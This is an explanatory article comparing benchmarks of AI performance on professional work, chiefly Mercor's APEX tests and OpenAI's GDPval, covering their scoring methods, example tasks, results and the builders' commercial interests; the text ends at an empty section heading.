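# Mercor's APEX-Agents compared with earlier benchmarks of professional work

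## What professional-work benchmarks measure and how they are scored

APEX-Agents is a benchmark of professional work, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, released it in January 2026. The tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and an AI system must complete them in a simulated client project with its own files, emails and office applications. Several organisations have built similar tests since late 2024, largely because they were dissatisfied with exam-style questions, which test a model's knowledge but reveal little about whether it can do paid work.

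The published results are hard to reconcile because the benchmarks test different work and score it differently. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) reported that experts rated 47.6% of the best model's output as good as or better than a human professional's when OpenAI released the test in September 2025. Near the end of that year, *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen et al., 2025) reported a top score of 67.0% on an earlier Mercor test, meaning that the model's answers satisfied an average of 67.0% of checklist items. In January 2026, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann et al., 2026) reported that the best agent fully completed 24.0% of tasks on a single try. Models had certainly not got worse in the roughly four months between the first and last of these results.

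Given a request and a few documents, a language model by itself writes one text response and stops. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a spreadsheet reader or a program that runs code, reads the result, and chooses the next call, repeating this until it submits an answer. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools and standing instructions, limits the number of steps, and shortens the record of a long session before the record outgrows what the model can take in at once. A score on an agent benchmark therefore depends on both the model and the harness, which is why Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* lists a harness beside every test the company runs.

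The deliverable is the final output, such as a memo, a spreadsheet, a slide deck, or sometimes a single number sent in reply to the person who asked for it.

Benchmark developers use "long-horizon" to mean different things. Patwardhan and colleagues use it for tasks that take a professional seven hours on average. Vidgen and colleagues use it for tasks that experienced professionals estimate would take one to two hours, but that require an agent to work across many files and applications. The second sense is more useful for agents, because a task can require many dependent steps even if a person can finish it in a few hours.

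### Marking against a checklist

A rubric is a checklist that experts write for one task. Each item, called a criterion, is a statement about the output that is either true or false. Bencheck and colleagues compare criteria to the unit tests that programmers write for code. Scoring an output means checking it against each criterion in the rubric, which took about 125,000 separate verdicts for the first APEX-Agents leaderboard. Mercor uses a judge model for this, a second language model that reads the output and one criterion at a time and returns "met" or "not met".

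In an invented example, a manager at a consulting firm wants a short memo on closing a client's warehouse. The rubric's four criteria require the memo to give the correct annual saving, closing cost and payback period, and to mention that the lease requires six months' notice. A model writes a memo that gets all three numbers right but omits the notice period.

A model that meets three of a task's four criteria scores 75% on that task. The benchmark's mean score is the average of these percentages over all tasks, so a task with two criteria counts as much as a task with ten.

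Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt at a randomly chosen task from the benchmark meets every criterion. The same memo fails under this measure because it meets only three of the four. On any given set of attempts, the mean score is at least as high as Pass@1, since a complete success counts as 100% in both, while an incomplete attempt counts as zero in Pass@1 but may earn partial credit in the mean.

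Whether Pass@1 or the mean score is fairer depends on what the experts put in the rubric. Vidgen and colleagues defend Pass@1 because their criteria are all must-haves, so an output that misses one is unfinished. They acknowledge that the mean score can be more informative for training a model because it reflects partial progress. Their defence of Pass@1 is reasonable to the extent that the rubric writers included only must-haves. In the warehouse example, the importance of the missing sentence depends on whether the manager reads the lease and adds it in a minute or forwards the memo unread, which may cost the client half a year's rent.

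There is also a compromise. TheAgentCompany is a simulated software firm in which agents do office tasks, and its builders, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, divided each task into checkpoints worth a set number of points. They defined a partial completion score as

partial score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × (1 if every checkpoint passed, otherwise 0).

If the four warehouse criteria were checkpoints of equal value, the memo would get 37.5%. The same memo can score 75%, 37.5% or zero depending on the scoring rule, even when graders agree on what it contains.

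Mercor ranks agents by different metrics in different publications. Its leaderboard page, *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, names mean score as the primary metric for ranking agents. The January paper ranks them by Pass@1, as does *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026), which announced the revised test.

### Repeated attempts

Language models do not give the same output every time, so a single run is weak evidence of how well a model does any one task. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent passes at least once in k attempts, and Pass^k is the share that it passes in all k. Suppose the model writes the warehouse memo four times and meets three, four, three and two of the four criteria. The mean score is still 75%, but the estimate of Pass@1 is 25%, because only one of the four attempts met every criterion. The task counts as passed under Pass@4 and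 failed under Pass^4.

For one task with a chance p of success on each independent attempt, the expected values are

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass^k = p^k.

A benchmark averages these over its tasks, and the averages depend on how p varies between tasks as well as on its mean. For example, two benchmarks could each have a Pass@1 of 25%. If every task on the first has a 25% chance of success, its Pass@8 is about 90% and its Pass^8 is practically zero. If the agent always succeeds at a quarter of the tasks on the second and never at the rest, both measures are 25%.

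On APEX-Agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed 23.0% of tasks on a single attempt (Pass@1), 40.0% at least once in eight attempts (Pass@8), and 11.0% on all eight attempts (Pass^8). It failed 60% of the tasks on every attempt and passed the remaining 29% on some attempts but not others.

Pass@k overstates how useful an agent is unless someone can identify the correct attempt. Foody, Vidgen and Nitski (2026) wrote in their launch post, *Introducing APEX-Agents*, that the best agents complete 40% of tasks "with 8 tries", which is GPT-5.2's Pass@8. To benefit from those eight tries, a banker would have to recognise the one correct valuation among plausible wrong ones, which may take much of the time needed to do the valuation. For work that nobody checks, Pass^k is closer to what an employer would care about because it measures consistency across attempts, which Bennett and colleagues call vital in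 professional work.

### Comparing deliverables with each other

GDPval's main measure, the win-or-tie rate, is how often graders judge a model's deliverable to be at least as good as a human expert's. The graders work in the relevant occupation and see the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, at least one of them by a human expert. They rank the deliverables against each other, so the measure needs no list of correct answers.

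The standard here is a professional's work, which may have faults of its own. The warehouse memo that omits the notice period could win if the professional got the annual saving wrong, and a memo with all four points could lose if the professional's was clearer. So nobody can convert a win-or-tie rate into a mean score or a Pass@1, or the reverse.

A win-or-tie rate of 50% indicates parity only if there are no ties. If a model and an expert were equal in quality and graders called a tie in a share t of comparisons, the model's win-or-tie rate would be (1 + t) ÷ 2, which is 60% when a fifth of comparisons are ties. The best win-or-tie rate on GDPval, 47.6%, means that graders preferred the expert's version in the other 52.4% of comparisons.

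The Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, uses a closely related measure called the automation rate. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, define it as the percentage of projects in which evaluators judge that the AI's deliverable completes the project at least as well as the human's. That judgement depends on whether a reasonable client would accept the work as commissioned. The best agent reached 2.5%, only a month after GDPval's 47.6%. The acceptance standard may explain some of that gap, but the projects were also far larger, so the gap should not be attributed to the choice of measure alone.

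Mazeika and colleagues also report Elo ratings, which rank competitors from the outcomes of many head-to-head comparisons. Only differences between ratings on the same scale are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary. If one agent is rated D points above another, its odds of winning a comparison are 10^(D/400) to 1, so a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, and a 200-point lead means odds of about 3.2 to 1, or a 76% chance. The Remote Labor Index has its human baseline at 1,000. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* is an outside rerun of OpenAI's tasks, using agents that have a command line and a web browser. Its scale has DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap open model from China, at 1,600, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A rating of 1,300 would therefore be well above the human baseline on the first scale but well below DeepSeek V4.1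 Flash on the second.

By late 2026, "GDPval score" could refer to three different measures. OpenAI's original figure is a win-or-tie rate, as judged by human experts. Artificial Analysis publishes an Elo rating. Mercor reports a mean score on 213 of the 220 public tasks, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge.

### The tests and their builders

| Date | Test | Builder | Size | Main measure | Who or what marks the work |
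|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | TheAgentCompany | Researchers mostly at Carnegie Mellon University | 175 tasks | Full and partial completion | Mostly programs, with a judge model for some tasks |
| September 2025 | APEX v1 | Mercor | 200 tasks | Mean score | Panel of judge models |
| September 2025 | GDPval | OpenAI | 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public | Win-or-tie rate | Human experts |
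| October 2025 | Remote Labor Index | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | 240 projects | Automation rate, Elo | Human evaluators |
| Late 2025 | APEX-v1-extended | Mercor | 400 tasks | Mean score | One judge model |
| January 2026 | APEX-Agents | Mercor | 480 tasks | Pass@1 | One judge model |
| September 2026 | APEX-Agents 1.1 | Mercor | 240 tasks | Pass@1 | A new judge model that gives hedged answers no credit |

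TheAgentCompany put agents in a simulated workplace in 2024, nine months before Mercor released a test that required a single written response, so the benchmarks did not get steadily harder over time.

Together, such tests cover a small part of the work people do. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 benchmarks to the US Department of Labor's list of occupational tasks and estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Mercor calls the result provisional because including more benchmarks would raise the coverage. Xu and colleagues caution that results on a selection of tasks do not show that any particular job is at risk of full automation.

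Mercor earns its money from the companies whose models it ranks. It pairs engineers, lawyers, doctors and other specialists with AI developers that need their judgement for training. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Mercor takes a flat percentage fee and passes much of the revenue on to the experts. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* cites financial documents that put gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. In November 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, by Mercor's co-founder (Foody, 2026), announced a $750 million funding round at a $20 billion valuation. That was double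 the October 2025 valuation. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) describes a plan to sell custom benchmarks and model training to ordinary businesses as well.

The APEX tests help to sell these services. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* page offers custom evaluations and training data directly below the leaderboard, and Mercor advertises more than 50,000 tasks for licence from the same network of experts that built APEX-Agents. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) reports that training on fewer than 1,000 expert-labelled tasks nearly doubled one open model's score on the benchmark. Mercor has a clear interest in a test on which models still have room to improve and can do so by training on the kind of data it sells. However, it published the original 480 tasks with their rubrics, reference answers and harness, so sceptics can rerun the benchmark themselves.

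OpenAI sells some of the models that GDPval ranks. Its launch statement for the benchmark, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), compared four OpenAI models with three from rivals, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing that result, but the statement's broader message, that the best models are approaching the quality of experts' work, benefits anyone who sells models. Scale AI, which helped to build the Remote Labor Index, competes with Mercor in training data, and Meta, another model developer, bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025.

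These interests alone don't explain the gap between the high and low scores, even though the model seller reported near-parity and the data seller reported failure. Mercor, the data seller, published both the 67.0% mean score and the 24.0% Pass@1 within about two months of each other, and it had the same customers both times.

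## Single responses marked against a checklist: Mercor's APEX index

The 67.0% mean score comes from APEX-v1-extended, the second version of Mercor's AI Productivity Index. Mercor launched the index in autumn 2025. Foody, Nitski and Vidgen (2025) justified the launch in *Introducing APEX* by arguing that the gap between existing tests and professionals' actual work was the biggest obstacle to AI's economic promise. They called the index "first-of-its-kind", which overstates its novelty, since the same post mentions GDPval.

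The extended version has 400 tasks, 100 for each of four jobs: investment banking associate, management consultant, associate at a large law firm, and primary care physician. Mercor keeps these tasks hidden so that developers cannot train on them, and publishes a separate set of 100 as examples.

### How the test works

Mercor recruited 137 experts who averaged more than seven years of experience in their industries. Candidates had a 30- to 45-minute interview, then a paid trial in which they wrote prompts and rubrics. Those who passed wrote tasks based on their daily work and found the documents each task needed, or created them if no free source existed. A reviewer had to approve the prompt before the expert could write the rubric, which was also reviewed. Bencheck and colleagues estimate that a professional would need 2.7 hours for the average task, with individual tasks ranging from half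 an hour to 20 hours.

Tasks come with an average of 3.70 source files, mostly office formats such as PDFs, spreadsheets and Word documents. A task's files can total up to 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, or roughly 75,000 English words. Mercor converts the files to text and adds them to the prompt, so the model receives the request and all the evidence at once, then writes a single response. It has no tools, so it cannot open the spreadsheets or run code, and it must do any arithmetic in its own reasoning.

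The rubrics average 14.81 criteria, from 12.17 in banking to 18.39 in medicine. The judge model is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its prompt includes the criterion and the response but not the task or its source documents, so the expert must have put the right answer in the criterion. Mercor collects eight responses from each model for every task and averages the scores, which requires about 47,000 verdicts per model.

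### A private-equity example

Task 1588, one of the published examples, shows how a response earns partial credit. TPG, a private-equity firm, is considering a leveraged buyout (a purchase that relies heavily on borrowed money) of a European distributor of heating and air-conditioning supplies. The model receives one spreadsheet of financial projections. It must raise projected payroll growth in the core business from 5% to 7% a year, then calculate the returns if TPG sells the company in fiscal 2028 at 15 times its EBITDA, a common measure of operating earnings, or in fiscal 2029 at 16 times.

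The request asks for the same five figures in each scenario, and each figure is one criterion:

| Figure | 2028 sale | Accepted range | 2029 sale | Accepted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' annual return (net IRR) | 29.79% | 29.49–30.09% | 27.36% | 27.09–27.63% |
| Investors' money back as a multiple of money in (net MOIC) | 2.84x | 2.81–2.87x | 3.35x | 3.32–3.39x |
| Fund manager's share of the profit (carry) | $16.671m | $16.505–16.838m | $21.228m | $21.016–21.441m |
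| Share of value created by earnings growth | 17.64% | 17.46–17.81% | 18.54% | 18.35–18.72% |
| Share of value created by selling at a higher multiple | 73.88% | 73.14–74.62% | 70.81% | 70.10–71.52% |

The tolerance is about 1% either way, and each correct figure adds ten percentage points to the task's score. But the figures are closely linked. The first scenario covers four years, so the annual return is the fourth root of the multiple, minus one. A model that gets the multiple wrong will almost certainly get the return wrong too.

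The request also sets out how to divide the proceeds. If investors put in equity E and the equity is worth X after n years, they first receive their money back with an 8% annual return, and what remains is the profit to split:

P = X − E × 1.08^n

Five percent of P goes to a pool for the company's managers. The fund manager takes 20% of the rest, or 0.19P, and the investors keep the remaining 0.76P.

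The rubric's answers imply that E is about $45 million. If a model forgot the 8% return and treated everything above E as profit to split, it would report a carry of about $19.8 million, a multiple of 2.75 and an annual return of 28.8% in the first scenario, all outside the accepted ranges. The same three figures would be wrong in the second scenario. But the mistake affects the two shares of value only through the managers' small pool, so those four figures, two per scenario, would stay just within tolerance. The response would score 40%, even though every figure for what the investors and the fund manager earn would be wrong and a partner at TPG would presumably have no use for it. A model that left payroll growth at 5% would start from the wrong earnings and could miss all ten figures.

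The example also shows how much the expert has to decide in advance. The request specifies the order of payments, the treatment of existing shareholders, the rounding and the definition of value created. Without those instructions, the task would have several defensible answers and the rubric would be unfair. In practice, however, deciding these points may be a good part of the associate's job.

### Scores in November 2025

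Mercor tested ten models from four developers at the end of November 2025, with reasoning set to the highest available level. The scores below are means for six of them.

| Model | Overall | Banking | Consulting | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 67.0% | 61.3% | 63.1% | 77.9% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 64.3% | 63.0% | 64.0% | 68.5% | 61.6% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 63.5% | 59.6% | 59.8% | 70.2% | 64.3% |
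| o3 (OpenAI) | 63.5% | 57.7% | 59.0% | 75.5% | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 63.1% | 55.2% | 58.4% | 74.0% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 59.4% | 44.3% | 51.9% | 77.4% | 64.0% |

The best score was 77.9% in law and 63.0% in banking. Differences in the criteria may explain part of this gap. Banking criteria usually require a number within 1%, and one mistake can make a response fail several of them. Mercor published a legal example with the first version, about a dead musician's copyrights. One of its criteria requires the response to look like a legal memo, and another requires it to be under 1,500 words. Most of the others require the response to state a rule or a conclusion, and a response can state one rule correctly after getting another wrong.

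GPT-5.1 was newer than GPT-5 but scored 7.6 points lower. Foody, Nitski and Vidgen (2025), in *Expanding the AI Productivity Index (APEX)*, thought this unsurprising because OpenAI had designed GPT-5.1 mainly to be more conversational. The decline may have a more specific cause, since nearly all of it came in banking (17.0 points) and consulting (11.2), the two jobs with the most calculation. GPT-5.1 lost only 0.5 points in law and 1.5 in medicine.

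A model's score on a task varied from run to run, with a mean standard deviation of 9.05 percentage points. One criterion is worth nearly seven points on a rubric of average length, so this amounts to gaining or losing one or two criteria. This variation matters a great deal to someone who relies on a single response, but it hardly affects the leaderboard, because averaging eight runs over 400 tasks reduces the resulting error to less than 0.2 points if the runs are independent. The choice of tasks is a much larger source of uncertainty. After a strict correction for the number of comparisons, Bencheck and colleagues still found significant differences in 35 of the 45 pairs of models.

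They also recalculated the ranking using how far each model scored above or below the models' average on each task, divided by the spread of the models' scores. Opus 4.5 rose from fifth to second, which they took as a sign that it was particularly strong on the hardest tasks. That does not quite follow, because the adjustment gives more weight to small leads on tasks where the models' scores are close together, and those tasks may be easy or hard.

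The 100 open tasks were harder than the hidden ones, even though the same kind of experts wrote both sets and the open tasks have shorter rubrics. GPT-5 scored 65.7% on the open tasks, 1.3 points below its main result, and Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better than on the hidden set. But Opus 4.5 fell from 63.1% to 54.7%, and GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each lost more than ten points. Bencheck and colleagues describe the open set as slightly more challenging, which understates an average drop of about six points across the ten models. Comparing a new model's score on the open tasks with the official leaderboard may therefore underrate the model considerably.

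### What changed from the first version

APEX v1.0, from September 2025, had 200 hidden tasks written by 76 experts. Three judge models, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, marked the responses, and a model's score on a task was the median of three runs. GPT-5 led 23 models with 64.2% in the original report, an earlier version of the paper by Bencheck and colleagues. GPT-5 scored 59.7% in banking, 64.8% in consulting, 70.5% in law and 62.0% in medicine. Grok 4 came second with 61.3%. OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 35.9%, and Microsoft's small Phi 4 Multimodal came last with 20.7%.

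The rubrics in v1.0 were about twice as long, with a mean of 29.09 criteria. Mercor shortened them by removing what it considered excess criteria from the old tasks and writing fewer for the new ones. One of the original examples suggests why. A consultant must forecast world demand for PET, the plastic in most drinks bottles, for each year from 2024 to 2030, and many of the rubric's 32 criteria check the same intermediate step for successive years. A response that misread the share of bottles made from PET would get all seven demand forecasts wrong, but it could still meet the 18 criteria on population and total bottles and score 56%.

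GPT-5's score rose from 64.2% on v1.0 to 67.0% on the extended test, but the test had changed and the model had not, so the increase does not show that it improved. Claude Opus 4.1's score fell from 55.3% to 51.4%, while o3's rose from 59.9% to 63.5%. A difference of three or four points between the two versions may therefore reflect only new tasks and new marking.

Switching to a single judge made marking faster but also meant Gemini 2.5 Pro marked its own responses and those of other Google models. The results show little sign of strong favouritism. Gemini 3 Pro did best in banking and consulting, where most criteria specify a number and leave the judge little discretion. In law, where a lenient judge could help a response more, Gemini 3 Pro finished well behind all three OpenAI models.

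### Scores since then

Mercor now calls the test APEX-1 and still runs new models on it. In late November 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Argon first, with a mean score of 81.1% (± 2.0 points). Two more Gemini 4 models followed, Carbon with 80.0% and Hydrogen with 76.9%. The share of criteria that the top model failed to meet had fallen from 33.0% to 18.9% in a year.

The APEX-1 leaderboard that Mercor maintains also gives the top scores for each job. Set beside the 2025 results, they show where the gains came from:

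| Job | Best mean score, November 2025 | Best mean score, November 2026 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management consulting | 64.0% | 87.0% | 23.0 |
| Investment banking | 63.0% | 83.6% | 20.6 |
| Medicine | 65.5% | 76.8% | 11.3 |
| Law | 77.9% | 79.7% | 1.8 |

Law had the highest top score in 2025, but that score has barely changed, and consulting and banking have overtaken it. It seems unlikely that models improved so much at financial calculation and hardly at all at legal analysis. Developers can train models more easily on problems with a checkable numerical answer, which would favour banking and consulting. The rubrics may also limit scores in law and medicine, because responses earn marks for mentioning particular points that the rubric's author chose.

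A medical example from v1.0 shows how such a ceiling could arise. A six-year-old boy keeps wheezing and catching infections, and the model has to recommend tests, give the likely diagnosis and propose a treatment. The rubric has 35 criteria. One requires the response to mention that a certain type of immune cell may be scarce in the condition, and another that autoimmune disease is its most common non-infectious complication. A doctor could do all three parts of the task well without mentioning either fact. The experts who wrote the v1.0 tasks and those who reviewed them also disagreed most about medicine. If law has the same problem, a top score near 80% may reflect the rubrics as much as the models' ability.

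The comparison over time has some weaknesses. Mercor describes the current judge only as a language model, so it is hard to tell whether the marking has stayed the same. Its methodology page lists four runs per task and its leaderboard page lists eight, though this should make little difference to an average over 400 tasks. Developers cannot train on the hidden tasks, but they can train on the 100 open ones, which Foody and colleagues explicitly offered for that purpose, and on similar tasks that Mercor sells. Such training could improve a model's skill at this kind of work, but it could also teach the model what Mercor's experts like to see in an answer, and the leaderboard cannot distinguish between the two.

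### The limits of supplied documents

A high APEX score shows that a model can read a limited set of relevant documents, apply professional knowledge to them and reason to specific conclusions. That is a substantial part of what junior bankers and lawyers do, and it is also close to what harder exams test. Across the models with published results, v1.0 scores had a mean correlation of 0.79 with scores on four academic benchmarks, about the same as the correlation among those benchmarks. Some correlation is inevitable when the models range in ability from Phi 4 to GPT-5, but APEX did not rank them in a radically different order.

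The expert has already found the right files and left out the irrelevant ones. The original report acknowledges that this makes the test relatively easy and that scores would be lower if models had to search for their evidence. The model doesn't use any office software either. In Task 1588, a real associate would probably hand over the revised spreadsheet so a colleague could check the formulas, but the rubric checks only the ten figures. The physicians Mercor surveyed for v1.0 estimated that they spend 20% of their time interviewing and examining patients and another 15% on procedures, and a written response can't cover any of that work.

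The v1.0 rubrics did not deduct marks for false or irrelevant statements, so a response could meet most of its criteria and still contain an invented fact. Very long responses might also have gained marks by covering everything. Mercor checked and found that length explained only 2% of the variation in scores, although two models, Qwen 3 235B and DeepSeek R1, scored well with repetitive and partly off-topic answers.

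Even a model with a fair mean score may not produce useful work. According to the original report, a response scoring 60% "might be effectively useless", because professional work often has value only once it meets a certain standard. The report also proposed adding software for the model to use and data rooms, which are shared collections of files that could support several tasks. Mercor built both into APEX-Agents.

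## Blind comparison with human experts' work: OpenAI's GDPval

GDPval came out in September 2025, the same month as the first version of Mercor's index. Unlike the index, it requires a model to produce the actual spreadsheet, slide deck or PDF, which experts compare with a professional's version. The experts can reward qualities that are hard to write into a rubric, such as a layout that a client can follow, but this makes the score depend partly on their taste.

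### Occupations and tasks

Patwardhan and colleagues chose the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US gross domestic product in the second quarter of 2024, from real estate (13.8%) to information (5.4%), which includes film and journalism. In each sector they selected the five mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. GPT-4o labeled each task on the Department of Labor's list for the occupation as digital or not.

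The result was 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Both GDPval and Mercor's tests include lawyers and financial analysts, but GDPval leaves out management consultants and doctors. The 60% threshold allows jobs with plenty of physical work, such as nursing, though GDPval tests only the work nurses do at a computer.

GDPval has 30 tasks for each occupation in its full set of 1,320 and five for each in its public subset of 220. Its win-or-tie rate is therefore not weighted by economic value, despite the benchmark's name. General and operations managers, who earn $477 billion a year in total, count the same as concierges, who earn $1.8 billion.

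The experts who wrote the tasks had at least four years' experience in the occupation and 14 on average, and only about one applicant in ten qualified. They based each request on their own past work, attached any files it needed and supplied a finished deliverable. Each task received five human reviews on average. Among other things, reviewers checked that someone else in the occupation could do the task with the material provided.

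In one auditing task that Patwardhan and colleagues published, the model receives a bank's spreadsheet of financial-crime risk metrics for two quarters. It must work out how many rows to test for a 90% confidence level and a 10% tolerable error rate, calculate the change between quarters in column J, and mark the sampled rows with a "1" in column K. Among other requirements, the sample must include five named entities with past problems, some rows with zeros in both quarters, and entries from every division. The model then submits a new spreadsheet with the sample on one tab and the sample-size calculation on another.

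Many different samples would meet these conditions, and even the sample size is debatable. The usual survey formula gives

n = 1.645² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 68 rows.

An auditor who expects to find no errors might instead use the smallest n for which 0.9^n is at most 0.1, which is 22. A rubric writer would have to choose one of these answers or allow for both. A grader comparing two spreadsheets can accept either answer and judge which spreadsheet would be more useful in an audit.

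The paper is inconsistent about how long the tasks take. Its main text gives an average of seven hours, a table for the public subset gives 9.49 hours, and the analysis of time savings uses 404 minutes (6.7 hours) for the same subset. The median of five hours better represents a typical task, because a few very long tasks, up to 100 hours, raise the average. All these figures are based on the experts' own estimates, which reviewers checked.

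OpenAI acknowledges that the tasks exclude manual work, personal data and proprietary software, as well as anything that requires communication with other people or extensive tacit knowledge. The set has 30 tasks per occupation, and Patwardhan and colleagues call it a "limited, initial cut" of knowledge work. They also say that the requests are more precise than real ones usually are, and GPT-5 did worse when they shortened the requests. GDPval tasks also begin after someone has decided what to produce. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who may need to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach.

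### One request, but with tools

OpenAI calls GDPval "one-shot", meaning that the model gets one request and nobody answers its questions or comments on a draft. The model can still do a lot of work before it submits, whereas in Mercor's index it writes a single response without tools.

Patwardhan and colleagues gave OpenAI's models web search and a code interpreter, with software installed for producing office documents, processing audio and designing mechanical parts. Some tasks would be almost impossible without such tools. An audio technician's task, for example, is to choose a $3,000 set of in-ear monitors for two singers and provide current prices and links to online retailers. With these tools, the models were agents in the ordinary sense, so GDPval cannot be used as an example of an earlier benchmark that tested AI without tools.

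The models did not all use the same tools. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that they ran Claude, Gemini and Grok in the developers' own apps because these handled files better than the programming interfaces did. This seems a reasonable way to get the best out of each model, but it means the ranking compares products as much as models. Outsiders also cannot repeat the test exactly, because OpenAI published some of its instructions to the models but not the full harness.

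### How experts compared the work

Each model attempted each of the 220 public tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt against the human deliverable. That makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Comparisons took over an hour on average, and graders wrote down their reasons for each choice.

The person who wrote each task also produced the human deliverable, which probably gave the experts an advantage. The experts based the tasks on their own past work and knew what they meant by each request, while the model had only the written request and the files.

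Graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. To calculate this, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the model won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the human won, and defined the agreement between two graders with verdicts H₁ and H₂ as

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|,

averaged over pairs of graders. A win and a tie therefore count as half an agreement.

The 71% agreement between graders is less reassuring than it looks, because some of it comes from chance. If two graders decided at random, without ties, and each preferred the model with probability w, they would agree in w² + (1 − w)² of cases. That is about 50% for a model close to parity, but 78% for one that wins 12.5% of the time, as GPT-4o did. Patwardhan and colleagues found more agreement on weaker models, so agreement on the best models was presumably below 71%.

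Averaging nine comparisons per task reduces the noise but does not remove its effect on the score. Graders' random mistakes move a win rate towards 50%, making it too high for a model that is worse than the experts and too low for one that is better.

The comparisons were not perfectly blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from file names but did not change the style or content of the deliverables. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders who guessed that a deliverable came from an AI might have rated it lower out of prejudice or higher out of enthusiasm, and the published results cannot show which was more common.

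OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5. It compares two deliverables using the request, the reference files and an expert-written rubric, then chooses the better one. It agreed with human graders 66% of the time, five percentage points less than they agreed with each other, though the same caution about chance applies. It was less reliable when grading work from OpenAI's stronger models, which fits other evidence that language models tend to favour their own output. It could not properly grade 12 of the 220 tasks, including some that needed internet access or programming languages other than Python. OpenAI released the grader as an experimental service and continued to recommend human experts.

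### Results in September 2025

Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate, 47.6%, followed by GPT-5 at about 39%, o3 at 35.2%, o4-mini at 29.1% and GPT-4o at 12.5%. In one sentence of the October 2025 version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half" of the tasks, but they corrected this to "just under half" in a later version.

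The standard error of Claude's score is between 1.1 percentage points, if all 1,980 comparisons were independent, and 3.4 points, if the nine comparisons on each task always came out the same way. Its lead over GPT-5 is therefore probably real, but its difference from 50% could reflect which tasks happened to be in the subset.

To find out why models lost, Patwardhan and colleagues used a model to sort the graders' written reasons into categories. The percentages below are shares of all comparisons, including those the model won.

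| Problem | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.68% | 2.22% | 3.43% | 3.18% |
| Missing deliverable | 1.77% | 1.36% | 7.78% | 6.01% |
| Missing content | 3.79% | 5.40% | 8.23% | 8.23% |
| Missing visuals | 2.42% | 2.47% | 3.23% | 3.43% |
| Wrong format | 0.56% | 0.81% | 4.19% | 4.90% |
| Unusable files | 0.96% | 0.81% | 1.36% | 0.86% |
| Broken formatting | 2.58% | 5.05% | 4.65% | 8.18% |

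Gemini and Grok often wrote that they would provide a file and then didn't, though their apps may have caused some of these failures. GPT-5 had more formatting problems than Claude, and many of its PDFs contained stray black squares until OpenAI changed the instructions it gave the model.

OpenAI's launch statement said that Claude excelled at aesthetics and GPT-5 at accuracy. The table supports the first claim better than the second, since the two models' rates of factual error differ by less than half a percentage point. The later version of the paper instead says that GPT-5 follows instructions particularly well, but the table shows little difference there either. Losses from missing items or wrong formats make up 8.5% of Claude's comparisons and 10.0% of GPT-5's, about a sixth of each model's losses.

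These categories explain less than a third of the losses for either model. The reported rates of factual error may also be too low. Graders had to decide which deliverable was better, so a wrong figure deep in a spreadsheet would appear in the table only if a grader noticed it and thought it worth mentioning.

File type made a large difference. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports the following win rates from one of the paper's charts:

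| File type | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 14% | 22% |
| Excel | 45% | 36% |
| Other formats | 50% | 49% |

Claude also reached 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint files. The Decoder suggests that neat formatting impressed graders even when the content was no better, an advantage that disappears in plain text. That may partly explain the gap, but Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the plain-text tasks also involve different occupations and kinds of work. Graders would have to see the same content with and without the formatting to separate the two effects. Layout is still part of the job when a client will see the slides.

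Models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. APEX-Agents tasks take professionals an estimated one to two hours, so they would be short by GDPval's measure. The time a person needs therefore cannot explain why these tasks are hard for agents.

### How bad the losses were

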